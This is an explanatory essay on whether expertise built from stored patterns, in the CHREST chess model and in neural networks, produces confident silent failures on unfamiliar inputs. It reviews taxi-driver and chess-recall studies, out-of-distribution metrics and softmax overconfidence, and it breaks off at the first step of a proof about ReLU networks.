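# Whether chunk-based expertise predicts silent failures on unfamiliar inputs, and whether more training makes them worse

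## The claim that expertise causes blind spots, and how to test it

Fernand Gobet and Peter Lane develop CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and REtrieval STructures), a computer model of how people become experts. Its best-known use is in chess, where the program scans positions from master games and stores the arrangements of pieces that keep turning up. Each stored arrangement is a chunk. *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures* (Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly, 2015) defines a chunk as a "meaningful unit of information built from smaller pieces of information". A chess player holds the chunk in long-term memory and recognises it in one go. On this theory, experts are people with thousands of chunks for their field.

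If experts see their field through stored patterns, they may force a case that matches none of them into the nearest one, or miss what is odd about it. Some general accounts of CHREST make this argument using the example of London's taxi drivers, who spend years memorising the city's streets. On these accounts, the training leaves drivers with rigid chunks that resist sudden change, and therefore with "blind spots" in situations that the old patterns don't cover.

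Researchers have a similar worry about neural networks, which also learn from many examples. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger note in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) that machine-learning models often give confident wrong answers on inputs that differ from their training data. Engineers call such inputs out-of-distribution. The plainer term "unfamiliar inputs" also applies to people, and means inputs of a kind that was absent, or almost absent, from the person's or model's training.

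### Where the claim comes from

Three works support very different parts of the taxi-driver version of the claim. The oldest, *Navigation-related structural change in the hippocampi of taxi drivers* (Maguire, Gadian and colleagues, 2000), is a brain-scanning study. It compared the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in spatial memory, in taxi drivers and other people, and found differences in volume that correlated with time in the job. The results concern anatomy, not chunks or performance on unfamiliar routes.

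Woollett and Maguire (2010), in *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, come much closer. Their drivers learned an unfamiliar Irish town better than non-drivers did, but had trouble learning new streets that the researchers had inserted into London. Woollett and Maguire write of "expert inflexibility", so that half of the claim can fairly be attributed to them. But they explain it by interference between old and new memories, which they liken to the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution comes to mind first and prevents a person from finding a better one. They never mention CHREST or chunks. Their results can't count as a test of the model because they derived no prediction from it and ran no simulation with it.

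The remaining work is Jonah Lehrer's "The Cognitive Cost of Expertise", a column published on Wired's science blogs on 19 November 2010. A chess blogger who recommended it about a week later said that Lehrer started from Adriaan de Groot's work with chess masters and moved on to the trade-offs of expert knowledge. Of the three works, only this column combines the chess tradition with the taxi drivers, and the wording about inflexible chunks is Lehrer's. Three days earlier, Jarrett's *How skilled are London taxi drivers at learning routes through unfamiliar towns?* (2010) had summarised the same experiment for the British Psychological Society. It quoted the phrase about expert inflexibility but did not mention chunks.

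The link between chunks and blind spots began as a columnist's interpretation of someone else's experiment. The interpretation might still be right, but the experiment isn't evidence for it because it studied something else.

*Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) traces the idea that experts are rigid to two older lines of research. Writers on creativity had long suspected that people who know a field well find it harder to break with its habits. Researchers studying skill acquisition had shown that practice makes a procedure automatic, and an automatic procedure is hard to stop once triggered. Chunking theory belongs to neither line and, according to the paper, predicts the opposite. As experts add chunks, the chunks become more finely differentiated, so experts pick up smaller details and have more responses to choose from. Greater expertise should therefore make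 people harder to trap in a stereotyped response.

Gobet helped develop CHREST and co-wrote that paper, so the reading is hard to dismiss. But the paper also uses chunks to explain why a familiar solution tends to come to mind first. More and larger chunks lead to it, so memory retrieves it faster. Chunking is evidently compatible with both rigid and flexible experts, so the question has to be settled with evidence.

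### Three predictions in one phrase

"Blind spots" packs together three predictions, and any of them could hold without the others:

1. Performance falls on unfamiliar inputs.
2. The expert or the model shows no sign of noticing.
3. More training makes both problems worse.

If expertise causes blind spots, experts should do worse on an unfamiliar case than less trained people do, or worse than they themselves would have done earlier. It isn't enough that experts do worse on unfamiliar cases than on ordinary ones, because nearly everyone does, including novices. Woollett and Maguire could not compare drivers with less trained people on the altered London, because people without a driver's knowledge of the city had nothing comparable to fit the new streets into. Instead, they compared the drivers' performance there with their performance in the Irish town.

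Failing to notice an error is separate from making one, and it is the most dangerous part of the claim. A silent failure is a wrong answer given with high confidence or with no sign of doubt, and a blind spot, in the strict sense, is a class of inputs on which silent failures are common. The benign alternative is graceful degradation, where performance falls gradually as inputs grow less familiar and confidence falls with it. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates this with a toy model that learns a sine wave from points between −π and π. Outside that range the model's predictions go wrong, but its estimate of its own uncertainty also widens, so a user can see that the predictions are unreliable. Valdenegro-Toro adds that most models in practical use cannot give this warning.

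A drop in performance doesn't show that a failure was silent. Bilalić and colleagues explain that when an old habit spoils a new task, people usually notice quickly because they start making mistakes. Einstellung is harder to notice because the familiar method still produces a solution, so nothing prompts a search for a better one. Woollett and Maguire's drivers had the first kind of problem, and they noticed it. When asked afterwards, they overwhelmingly reported that the altered London had been the harder task.

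The claim matters most for its prediction that blind spots grow with training. If they do, they are a result of expertise rather than a stage that learners pass through, and the most experienced doctor or the most heavily trained network is the one to worry about. Woollett and Maguire found no support for this prediction, since none of their measures correlated significantly with years of taxi driving.

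All three predictions should distinguish between failing to recognise that a case is new and recognising it but struggling to learn it. A doctor who mistakes a rare disease for a common one has the first problem, while a doctor who knows that the treatment guidelines have changed but keeps prescribing the old dose has the second. The taxi experiment tested only learning. The instructions warned drivers that the area would seem familiar but that "some of it has been rebuilt", and the drivers then had four viewings to learn the changes. The experiment did not test whether they would have noticed the rebuilding unprompted. A neural network whose developers have stopped training it no longer learns from the cases it processes, so only the first kind of failure is relevant to it.

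### Near and far

How unfamiliar an input is matters as much as whether it is unfamiliar. Far inputs have little in common with the training material, while near inputs closely resemble it but differ in something that matters. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) gives standard examples from image recognition. Small colour photographs are far inputs for a network trained on handwritten digits. If a network has instead learned ten categories of those photographs, photographs in the same style from other categories are near inputs. Near inputs tend to be harder for existing detectors to catch. The paper adds an "adjacent" kind that overlaps even more with the training material, such as a face from the training set with a new expression, and warns that success on the usual benchmarks doesn't guarantee safety on such inputs. Krumpl and colleagues add an "extreme" group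 beyond the far inputs, in which networks trained on photographs of objects receive handwritten digits or thumbnail pictures of clothing.

The taxi experiment fits the same scale. For London drivers, the Irish town was a far input and the altered London was a near one, and they had trouble with the altered London. Woollett and Maguire attributed this to the similarity between the new streets and the ones already in memory. The blind-spot claim is most plausible for near inputs like this, such as a chess position with one piece moved or an ordinary-looking X-ray with one wrong shadow. Evidence that experts cope well with wholly unfamiliar inputs therefore doesn't refute the claim, and evidence that a network behaves erratically on random noise does little to support it.

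### Counting silent failures

To test whether silent failures grow, one needs a number. The silent failure rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a person or model answers wrongly with confidence at or above some threshold:

silent failure rate = (wrong answers at or above the threshold) ÷ (all unfamiliar inputs)

A person can state their confidence as a percentage, while a classifier's confidence is often taken to be the highest probability it assigns to any label. Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses this probability as its baseline score.

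In an invented example, a model receives the same 100 unfamiliar inputs after short training and again after long training, with a confidence threshold of 90%.

| | After short training | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong answers at 90% confidence or more | 15 | 30 |
| Silent failure rate | 15% | 30% |
| Share of errors that are silent | 25% | 60% |

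After long training, the model gets ten more answers right, but its silent failures double. A user who double-checks every answer below 90% confidence would have let 15 errors through before and would now let through 30. This example contradicts the prediction about performance but supports the prediction that silent failures get worse.

The rate of confident errors means little without the model's accuracy, because a model that is never 90% confident scores a perfect zero. The 90% threshold is also arbitrary, so a result that disappears at 80% or 95% is weak evidence. It also helps to run the same count on familiar inputs. If confident errors double there too, long training has made the model overconfident in general, and blind spots add nothing to the explanation.

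Measuring calibration is not enough to test for silent failures. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so nine in ten of the answers a well-calibrated classifier gives at 90% confidence should be correct. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) points out that even a perfectly calibrated classifier can produce many silent failures. For example, a thousand answers at 90% confidence would include a hundred confident errors.

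The invented model shows that one measure can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose it also gave 20 right answers at 90% confidence or more after short training, and 45 after long training. Then 20 of its 35 confident answers were right after short training (57%), and 45 of 75 after long training (60%). It is badly overconfident both times, but its calibration at the top of the scale has, if anything, improved a little. Silent failures still doubled because the model is confident much more often after long training.

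Bungert and colleagues use "silent failure rate" for a different quantity, the area under the risk-coverage curve. Starting with all the answers, they remove the least confident one at a time and average the error rates of the answers left at each step. The score depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size. If long training raised every confidence by the same few points, the score would not change, but the number of errors made with over 90% confidence could jump. Their measure suits comparing one confidence score with another, but the number of errors above a threshold is more relevant to someone deciding whether to act on a single answer.

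Much of the work on neural networks reports another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector scores each input for how familiar it looks, and AUROC is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) counts a tie as half. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.90 and 0.50. Of the six possible pairs, the familiar input scores higher in four, ties in one and scores lower in one, so AUROC is 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75.

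AUROC measures how well a model's signals separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, which is part of noticing, but it doesn't count silent failures. If every familiar input scores 0.99 and every unfamiliar one 0.93, AUROC is a perfect 1, yet every error on the unfamiliar inputs still passes a 90% threshold. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the answers are right. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that a detector meant to catch a classifier's mistakes should be scored on those mistakes. In Krumpl and colleagues' benchmark, the unfamiliar pictures belong to none of the categories the networks were trained on, so any label is wrong by construction. The benchmark can therefore show whether a network detects unfamiliar inputs, but not whether its accuracy on them rises or falls with training.

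### What "more training" means

People use "more training" for at least three things, and the blind-spot claim could be true of one and false of the others.

Repetition means more passes over the same material, as when the driver covers the same streets for another year or the network trains again on the same million pictures. This sense best fits the idea that patterns harden with use. Variety means new material, such as other cities or unusual cases. It complicates any test, because the extra training makes some unfamiliar inputs familiar. An improvement may then mean only that the blind spot has moved to inputs the test doesn't cover. A change of method alters how the learning happens, as when a coach starts setting trick positions or an engineer trains a network on blended images.

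Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 networks with the same design and training photographs. They found that detection of unfamiliar inputs improved with accuracy up to a point, then declined slightly. The networks differed mostly in training method, so this decline doesn't prove that too much training harms a network's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. Even the group with improved training recipes can combine longer schedules with other changes, so the decline can't be attributed to repetition alone.

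The different senses of "more training" are even harder to separate in people. A driver with twenty years' experience has repeated the same routes thousands of times, but has also had to adapt to new roadworks and traffic flows every working day, and is older than a colleague who qualified last year. An engineer can save a copy of a network partway through training, keep training the original on the same data, and test both on the same hundred inputs. Studies of human experts mostly have to compare different people, who differ in many ways besides practice.

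## How CHREST learns patterns and what it does with unfamiliar ones

Researchers can compare CHREST before and after more training, as they can with a neural network. They stop its training when its memory reaches a chosen size, and test a small memory and a large one on the same positions. The results show how chunk-based expertise should cope with unfamiliar positions, at least when the task is to remember them.

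### From de Groot to template theory

In 1946 Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, reported an experiment in which chess players saw a tournament position for a few seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Masters rebuilt almost all of it, while weaker players rebuilt far less. Gobet (1998) recounts in *Memory for the Meaningless* that de Groot and his students tried meaningless positions in 1964, found that players of every level did equally badly, and thought the result too obvious to publish. William Chase and Herbert Simon published the same finding in 1973 and explained it with the chunking theory. They proposed that masters have ordinary short-term memories but can remember much more of the board because a whole chunk takes up only one place in memory.

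CHREST's learning mechanism came from EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), a program that Edward Feigenbaum and Simon built around 1960 to simulate how people memorise verbal material. Simon and a colleague adapted it to chess, and *A computer model of chess memory* (Gobet, 1993) presented CHREST as the successor. Three years later Gobet and Simon extended chunking into template theory, because the older theory predicted that experts would store new positions in long-term memory more slowly than they do, and it did not account for the broad descriptions that strong players use, such as the name of an opening. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots. A player who recognises the core knows what sort of position it is and can quickly store the details in the slots.

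### Sorting, comparing and storing

CHREST's simulated eye lands on a square and takes in the pieces up to two squares away. The program then sorts those pieces through a discrimination network, a tree of tests that starts from a root. Each test checks which item comes next. The program follows a branch that fits, tries the branches below it, and stops at a node when none fits. Each node holds an image, which is the program's stored record of a pattern. The program never backtracks while sorting and never erases a node.

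The program learns by comparing the image with the board. If the image agrees with the board but lacks some of its pieces, the program adds to the image, a step called familiarisation. If the two disagree, the program grows a new branch and node so that it sorts the two patterns to different nodes next time, which is called discrimination. If they match completely, nothing changes.

In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters give the rules for templates in the version of CHREST they ran. A node qualifies for a slot if it contains at least five elements and more than three nodes below it share a square, a type of piece or a smaller chunk. For example, if four continuations of a castled position all put a piece on f3, but not always the same one, the program can create a slot for whichever piece stands there.

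In this version, visual short-term memory holds pointers to three chunks in long-term memory. Earlier simulations of random positions had matched players best with a limit of three or four chunks. New chunks push out old ones, but the program keeps the largest chunk until it finds a larger one.

Each step takes simulated time. The figures below combine those of Gobet and Gobet and Waters.

| Step | Simulated time |
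|---|---|
| Carrying out one test in the network | 10 milliseconds |
| Comparing two symbols | 50 milliseconds |
| Placing a pointer in short-term memory | 50 milliseconds |
| Filling a template slot | 250 milliseconds |
| Enlarging a stored image | 2 seconds |
| Growing a new branch | 8 seconds |

Most of the chess experiments show each position for five seconds. That is long enough for the program to recognise many chunks and fill several slots, but too short for it to grow a single branch. The program can therefore use only the patterns it already has when it sees an unfamiliar position.

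### A fourth pattern arrives

Chess players name squares by a letter for the column and a number for the row, so White's king starts on e1 and usually castles to g1. To see how CHREST handles an unfamiliar pattern, suppose its network has learned three patterns, each of which takes only one test to reach.

| Node | Test that leads to it | Stored image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White king on g1 | White king g1, white pawns f2, g2, h2 |
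| 2 | White knight on c3 | White knight c3, white pawns c4, d4 |
| 3 | Black king on g8 | Black king g8, black pawns f7, g7, h7 |

The next pattern has a white king on g1, a pawn on f2, a bishop on g2 and a pawn on g3. Two of these four pieces belong to node 1. The king passes the first test and there are no tests below it, so the program retrieves node 1. This takes at most three tests and one pointer, or 80 milliseconds.

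The program retrieves the whole image, including two pawns that aren't on the board. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (Bennett and Gobet, 2025) explains that an image may be larger than the set of tests that leads to it. A match on one piece can therefore bring back four. If the program rebuilt the board from this chunk, it would put the king and the f2 pawn in the right places, but it would fail silently on a small scale by putting a pawn where the bishop stands, adding another on h2, and leaving out the pawn on g3.

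With more time, the program would compare the image with the board, find that they differ at the third piece, and add a branch below node 1 for the bishop on g2. It would sort the next king with a bishop beside it down that branch. The old pattern would stay where it was, and the program could now tell the two patterns apart.

The outcome also depends on where the program starts. If it reads the bishop first, no test at the root fits, and it retrieves nothing. Bennett and Gobet describe this weakness in older chunking models of language, which could have learned "Liverpool" and still fail to recognise "zLiverpool". Their own program, CogAct, is the newest in the CHREST line. It reads the input repeatedly, dropping items from the front each time, until it finds a pattern it has learned, so it recognises "zLiverpool" and even "zLiverzool". This makes the program more robust to small changes,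 but also less likely to retrieve nothing when the input really is strange.

### Does the program notice?

In the example, the mismatch between the board and the nearest known pattern marks something to learn, but it can't separate a routine variation from a position unlike anything in the training games. One misplaced pawn has the same effect as ten misplaced pieces, and mismatches occur constantly in ordinary study because new master games keep differing from the stored images. In Bennett and Gobet's account, retrieval ends when the tests run out, and the program compares the image with the input only if it goes on to learn, so a program that only retrieves never makes the comparison.

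Stopping at the root is closer to a real "don't know". This happens with far inputs that share no starting item with any stored pattern. A near input usually does share one, so it gets past the root. In chess, even far inputs should rarely stop at the root as the network grows. With twelve kinds of piece, counting colours separately, and 64 squares, there are at most 768 combinations of piece and square. A network with tens of thousands of nodes has room for a test for each combination, and once it has them all, the program will get past the root on any board with a piece on it.

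The size of the chunks that a position brings to mind could indicate how familiar the position is. In people, Gobet and Simon (1996) found in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* that masters' largest chunk averaged 11.2 pieces on game positions and 4.1 on random ones. An engineer could easily turn chunk size into a familiarity score, but CHREST uses it only to select which chunk to keep in short-term memory.

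*A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks* (Singaravadivelan and Langley, 2026) presents TRELLIS, a recent relative of CHREST that does have an explicit check. TRELLIS learns grammar from sentences already divided into phrases. It accepts a group of words as a chunk only if the group falls under a category that the program has used often enough before. When no group passes, it stops with a partial analysis instead of forcing the words into a pattern. But the count of past uses only goes up, so more training weakens the check. Singaravadivelan and Langley note that it holds back many candidates early in learning and has little effect later. Nobody yet knows how much that matters for unfamiliar inputs, because they tested parsing only on new sentences from the grammar that TRELLIS had studied.

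CHREST's recall simulations contain nothing that corresponds to confidence. CogAct does have a confidence score, for sorting texts and music into categories:

confidence in a category = activation of that category's chunks ÷ activation of all categories' chunks

The scores always add up to 1, so they only compare the known categories with one another and leave no option for "none of these". Bach gets 67% whether the activations of the Bach and Mozart chunks are 2 and 1 or 200 and 100, so the score doesn't show how little the program recognised.

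Bennett and Gobet trained CogAct on four composers and tested it on 60 other pieces, 42 of which it classified correctly. Its Chopin training pieces were all études and nocturnes, and it attributed a Chopin waltz to Mozart with 68% confidence, higher than for any of the fifteen Bach pieces it classified correctly. In a test with six authors, it classified 41 of 60 texts correctly. It misattributed all five excerpts from James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, with confidence between 23% and 31%. Low confidence did not reliably indicate an error, however, because it also attributed *A Christmas Carol* correctly to Dickens with only 30% confidence.

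People can fail the same way. Bennett and Gobet also asked six conservatory students to name the composers of unfamiliar excerpts and rate their confidence. One student was fully confident in six of her twenty answers, but three of those were wrong, including a Mozart fugue that she took for Bach. A version of CogAct trained on her listening history also gave its highest score, 80%, to a wrong answer. This is only one student and twenty excerpts, but recognising a familiar style evidently doesn't guarantee a correct answer for either the student or the model.

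### Why mirror images hurt

A mirror-image chess position makes a good near input because reflection moves the pieces to different squares but preserves every attack and defence. It also preserves the value of the position, except occasionally when a player still has the right to castle. Reflection should therefore affect players' recall if they store particular pieces on particular squares, but not if they store general relations such as "pawn defends bishop".

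Gobet and Simon ran the test on a simplified CHREST and on 25 players. They grew the program to 70,000 nodes, stopping at 14 sizes to test its recall of 50 new positions in four versions. Averaged over all sizes, it recalled 65.4% of the pieces in normal positions. It recalled only slightly less, 63.2%, when the board was flipped top to bottom, which in effect gives White's formation to Black. Recall fell to 53.3% when the board was flipped left to right, and to 52.5% when it was flipped both ways.

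The left-right flip does more damage because chess positions are not symmetrical from left to right. In a database of 10,500 games, 82% of White's kings stood on the king's side after twenty moves and 10% on the queen's side. A left-right flip sends most kings to the rarer side, where the network has stored fewer patterns involving them. A top-to-bottom flip doesn't move kings between the king's side and the queen's side.

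The players saw each position for five seconds. Gobet and Simon combined the results for the normal and top-to-bottom flipped versions, and those for the two versions with a left-right flip. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

| Players | Pieces recalled without left-right flip | Pieces recalled with left-right flip | Share of recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77.3% | 62.9% | 19% |
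| Experts | 49.7% | 38.6% | 22% |
| Class A (good club players) | 34.5% | 27.5% | 20% |

Masters' recall fell the most in absolute terms, by 14.4 percentage points against 7.0 for club players, but every group lost about a fifth of its recall. Masters still recalled more from flipped boards than experts did from normal ones. These results contradict the prediction that greater expertise lowers performance on unfamiliar inputs, although the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs widens with expertise.

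The types of error are better evidence about blind spots than the totals are. On the flipped boards, players mostly left out more pieces, which is a visible failure. If they had imposed familiar patterns on those boards, they should have placed more pieces wrongly. Masters omitted 2.0 pieces from normal positions and 6.0 from left-right flips, while their wrong placements rose only from 3.9 to 4.7. Across the groups, the rise in wrong placements wasn't statistically significant. However, Gobet and Simon had asked players not to guess systematically, which may have encouraged omissions. Questioning afterwards found no player who had worked out how the positions had been altered.

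Experts, who rank between masters and club players, placed 7.8 pieces wrongly on normal positions, about twice as many as either of the other groups. This complicates the idea that errors grow with skill. Gobet and Simon suggest an explanation based on template theory. Club players recognise few templates and so have few to misapply. Masters have templates with enough slots to correct the details. Experts recognise the type of position but lack slots for its peculiarities, so they place some of the template's usual pieces by mistake. If that is right, errors from over-applied patterns should peak at middling skill and then decline. Gobet and Simon were explaining their own data, so a new experiment would have to confirm their account.

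The mirror-image study also bears on how many chunks a master needs. Simon and Gilmartin had estimated 50,000, roughly the vocabulary of an educated adult. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that masters might need far fewer, because one chunk could serve for both colours and for many places on the board. The losses under reflection are evidence against this, since chunks that ignored location would have survived it. Gobet and Simon concluded that 50,000 was not excessive, though it is still only an order-of-magnitude estimate inferred from a model. When Gobet and Waters later matched networks to players, their grandmaster network had 300,009 nodes.

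Pertti Saariluoma, whose experiments Gobet and Simon review, had tested the role of location in a different way. He assembled boards from quarters of four different games, keeping each quarter in its proper corner. The resulting positions made no sense, and some were illegal, yet players recalled them about as well as real ones. When he instead moved quarters to the opposite corner, recall of those quarters dropped sharply. Players can evidently remember an unfamiliar board when its parts are familiar. Recall scores don't show whether the players noticed that the positions made no sense.

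### Why random positions leave experts a small advantage

Random positions, which researchers usually make by scattering the pieces from a real game over the board, are further from the training material. CHREST's recall of these positions kept rising slowly as its network grew. This contradicted textbooks, which for years had reported that masters lost their whole advantage on random positions.

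Gobet describes this as a serious worry at first, and it sent him and Simon back to the published experiments. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) found 13 in which players had seen random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's famous study, in which one master did worse than one novice. The advantage is small, about one extra piece for every 400 Elo points, which is roughly the gap between a good club player and a master. On game positions, the same gap is worth about five pieces. Most of the studies were too small to detect such a small difference alone. Better guessing doesn't explain the advantage, since masters in the team's own experiments placed no more wrong pieces than weaker players did.

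This happens because familiar patterns sometimes turn up by chance. If eight white pawns are scattered at random on a board, the chance that two particular squares both hold one is (8/64) × (7/63), or 1 in 72. For four particular squares it is about 1 in 9,000. Shuffled boards therefore sometimes contain small chunks, but almost never large chunks or templates. Someone who knows more small chunks will find more of these chance matches, but the gains shrink with training because the patterns a network learns late tend to be larger and less common.

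In Gobet's 1998 simulation, larger networks recalled random positions better, as did stronger players. Networks of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 nodes recalled 10.5%, 15.6% and 20.3% of random positions when their short-term memory held four chunks. Class A players, experts and masters recalled 11.7%, 17.0% and 23.7%. Gobet acknowledges that the match between network sizes and player groups was loose. The 1993 version of the program fitted human recall less well, recalling 7.8 pieces from random positions where people recalled about four.

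The effect also appears outside chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled 28 samples with 903 participants, including musicians reading shuffled notes and programmers reading shuffled lines of code. The mean correlation between skill and recall was .41. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for their absence lowered the correlation to .29. Squaring these correlations shows that skill is associated with about 17% of the variation in recall, or 8% after the correction. The correlation was .42 for games, .36 for programming and .69 for music. Sala and Gobet suspect that the music correlation is high because five notes on a stave leave little room for randomness. For sport and for a mixed group of other fields, which included one small study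 of taxi drivers hearing street names in random order, the results were too uncertain to rule out a correlation of zero.

### Rival explanations

Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang proposed in 1998 that expert memory could be explained without chunks. On their constraint attunement hypothesis, experts remember well because they are attuned to the constraints of their field, from the rules for moving pieces to sensible strategies. The more constrained the material is, the larger the experts' advantage can be, and they should have no advantage on material without constraints. Vicente and Wang pointed out that a shuffled game position still has some constraints, such as one king of each colour and a plausible number of pawns. They proposed choosing the pieces at random as well as their squares, and predicted that the experts' advantage would then vanish.

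Gobet and Waters ran that experiment with 36 players, from weak club players to grandmasters, who saw five kinds of position for five seconds each. In the truly random positions, a board might have three black knights and no black king, and only about one in 34 would have exactly one king of each colour. On other boards, they randomised only a third or two thirds of the pieces. Before the experiment, they had run CHREST on the same kinds of position, with all its parameters unchanged from earlier work. The table gives the extra recall, in percentage points, associated with 100 more points on the British rating scale, which is about the gap between an average club player and a grandmaster.

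| Position | CHREST's prediction | Players |
|---|---|---|
| One third random | 21.6 | 11.0 |
| Two thirds random | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Shuffled game pieces | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Truly random | 6.1 | 5.2 |

Stronger players kept a small advantage of about one and a quarter pieces even on truly random boards. This contradicts Vicente and Wang's prediction, though their broader idea that more constraint brings a larger advantage held up well. The raw averages did not rise consistently with skill, as grandmasters scored 14.8% and the next group 16.3%. Gobet and Waters concede that stronger players might identify pieces faster, which would help on any board.

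The boards with one third of the pieces randomised matter most for blind spots because they are closest to real positions. CHREST predicted that grandmasters would recall 53.0% of the pieces, but they recalled 28.1%, so the model greatly overestimates expert recall on inputs that are close to familiar ones. Gobet and Waters suggest that players who had seen many strange boards in a row stopped trying to memorise the whole board and focused on one corner or row. When they limited the program's gaze to two rows, its results came closer to the players'. This explanation is plausible, but they hadn't recorded the players' strategies. If the explanation is wrong, the gap would mean that human expertise breaks down faster than chunking implies when a familiar scene is partly wrong.

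Other rival theories attribute expertise to larger structures. Holding emphasised general knowledge of chess, which does not explain why experts would have an advantage on a meaningless board. K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts have a stable set of retrieval cues, such as a mental chessboard, to which they can attach new information quickly. Gobet objected in 1998 that this predicted too much recall of random positions. Gobet and colleagues later objected that the theory, when programmed as a model, produced anything from 10% to 100% recall depending on its settings, so it could fit almost any result. The two objections are somewhat at odds, but both favour a theory that makes specific numerical predictions. CHREST does this, and some of its predictions came before the data, although its own developers ran most of the tests.

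### What should happen as the network grows

In the mirror-image simulations, recall of every version rose with the logarithm of the number of nodes, so each tenfold growth of the network added about the same amount. Recall of random positions showed the same slow rise in Gobet's three networks. Larger networks never did worse on unfamiliar positions in these simulations, but the gap between their recall of familiar and unfamiliar positions grew. For mirror images, the gap widened until the network had about 2,500 nodes and then held steady, so a master does most of their learning after the gap has stopped growing.

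The theory gives mixed predictions about whether more training helps the model notice unfamiliar patterns. As the network grows, it gains more first tests, so it should more often retrieve something familiar instead of nothing. It also gains branches further down, so what it retrieves should fit the board better. In the worked example, one extra branch was enough to stop the network confusing a pawn with a bishop. Wrong retrievals should become rarer for types of pattern the network has met, but it still merges patterns that its training never required it to separate. However much it grows, the network does not report when a pattern is only a partial match.

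Once every image matches its pattern, showing the program the same positions again teaches it almost nothing, because a perfect match triggers no learning. Repetition alone should therefore barely change how it handles unfamiliar boards. The learning mechanisms add nodes and enlarge images, but they don't strengthen a node each time the program visits it, so they don't support the popular idea that chunks harden with use. Training on new material does change the network, and each new branch lets the program make a distinction it couldn't make before.

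This is why Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet claim that finer chunks should make experts more flexible. The claim also assumes that the expert has stored a different response to each situation, because otherwise distinguishing them doesn't help. Parts of the program also work against flexibility. It can build extra links to a node, so that a pattern can be reached by several routes, though in the 1993 version these links accumulated slowly, from 4 after 100 positions to 20 after 2,843. Short-term memory keeps the largest chunk until a larger one replaces it, which favours the first big pattern to fit. After recognising a chunk, the simulated eye looks first at squares where the network predicts that chunk will continue, so the program tends to find evidence for the pattern before evidence against it.

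Under template theory, an expert can therefore have more alternatives available but be slower to reach them when a common pattern fits most of the board. Which effect is stronger should depend on how often the rare alternative appeared in training and whether the expert keeps looking after the first match.

### Remembering a position and choosing a move

All these results concern recall, which chess players rarely need for its own sake. Gobet and Waters call good recall a side effect of learning to play. In the full theory, chunks bring moves and plans to mind. The version they ran stored only patterns of pieces and sequences of moves. An extension of CHREST that chose moves by recognising patterns played weak chess.

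A player's recall of a position can be better or worse than their choice of move in it. A master who remembers only 60% of a mirrored position might still find the best move, given time to calculate, because the tactics haven't changed. A player might also remember a position perfectly but choose badly because a familiar pattern suggests the wrong move, which is what the Einstellung experiments test. Gobet and Simon give an example of how a pattern's meaning can change with its location. A white bishop on e3, defended by a pawn on d2, controls nine squares of an otherwise empty board. With the bishop on h7 and the pawn on g6, the bishop controls only one. Someone who recognised only "bishop defended by pawn" would remember the relation correctly but could still badly misjudge the bishop's value.

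## Why a neural network can be confident about inputs unlike its training data

Like CogAct, neural networks that sort photographs or X-rays into categories usually cannot answer "none of these". Because of how they calculate confidence, they can fail silently on unfamiliar inputs, and further training can make them more confident without changing any of their answers.

### From scores to confidence

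A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list. Suppose a network has learned to label photographs as cat, dog or horse. For each photograph, its last layer produces three raw scores called logits, which can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into confidences:

confidence in a label = e^(its logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all labels

Softmax converts logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse into confidences of 67%, 24% and 9%. A photograph of a teapot also gets three confidences that add up to 100%, because softmax divides the total among only those three labels. The least confident output possible is an even split of 33% each. But a blurred photograph of an animal that could be any of the three should also get an even split, so the user can't tell from the confidences whether an image is ambiguous or fits none of the labels.

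Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, distinguish uncertainty between known classes from uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on handwritten digits can learn to be uncertain about a figure halfway between a 1 and a 7, because its training data contains both digits, but nothing in that data teaches it to be uncertain about a picture of a shirt. Adding an "other" label would require examples of unfamiliar inputs, and Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, point out that there may be infinitely many kinds of these.

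Softmax also depends only on the gaps between logits, not on their overall level. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same 67%, 24% and 9% as logits of 2, 1 and 0. If a low overall level indicated that the input contained little the network had learned to detect, the percentages shown to the user would not reflect that.

### Why confidence can approach 100% far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network becomes almost certain about some inputs that are nothing like its training data. The networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. The proof goes like this:

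1. For a given input, each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, so the logits change in straight lines as the input changes.
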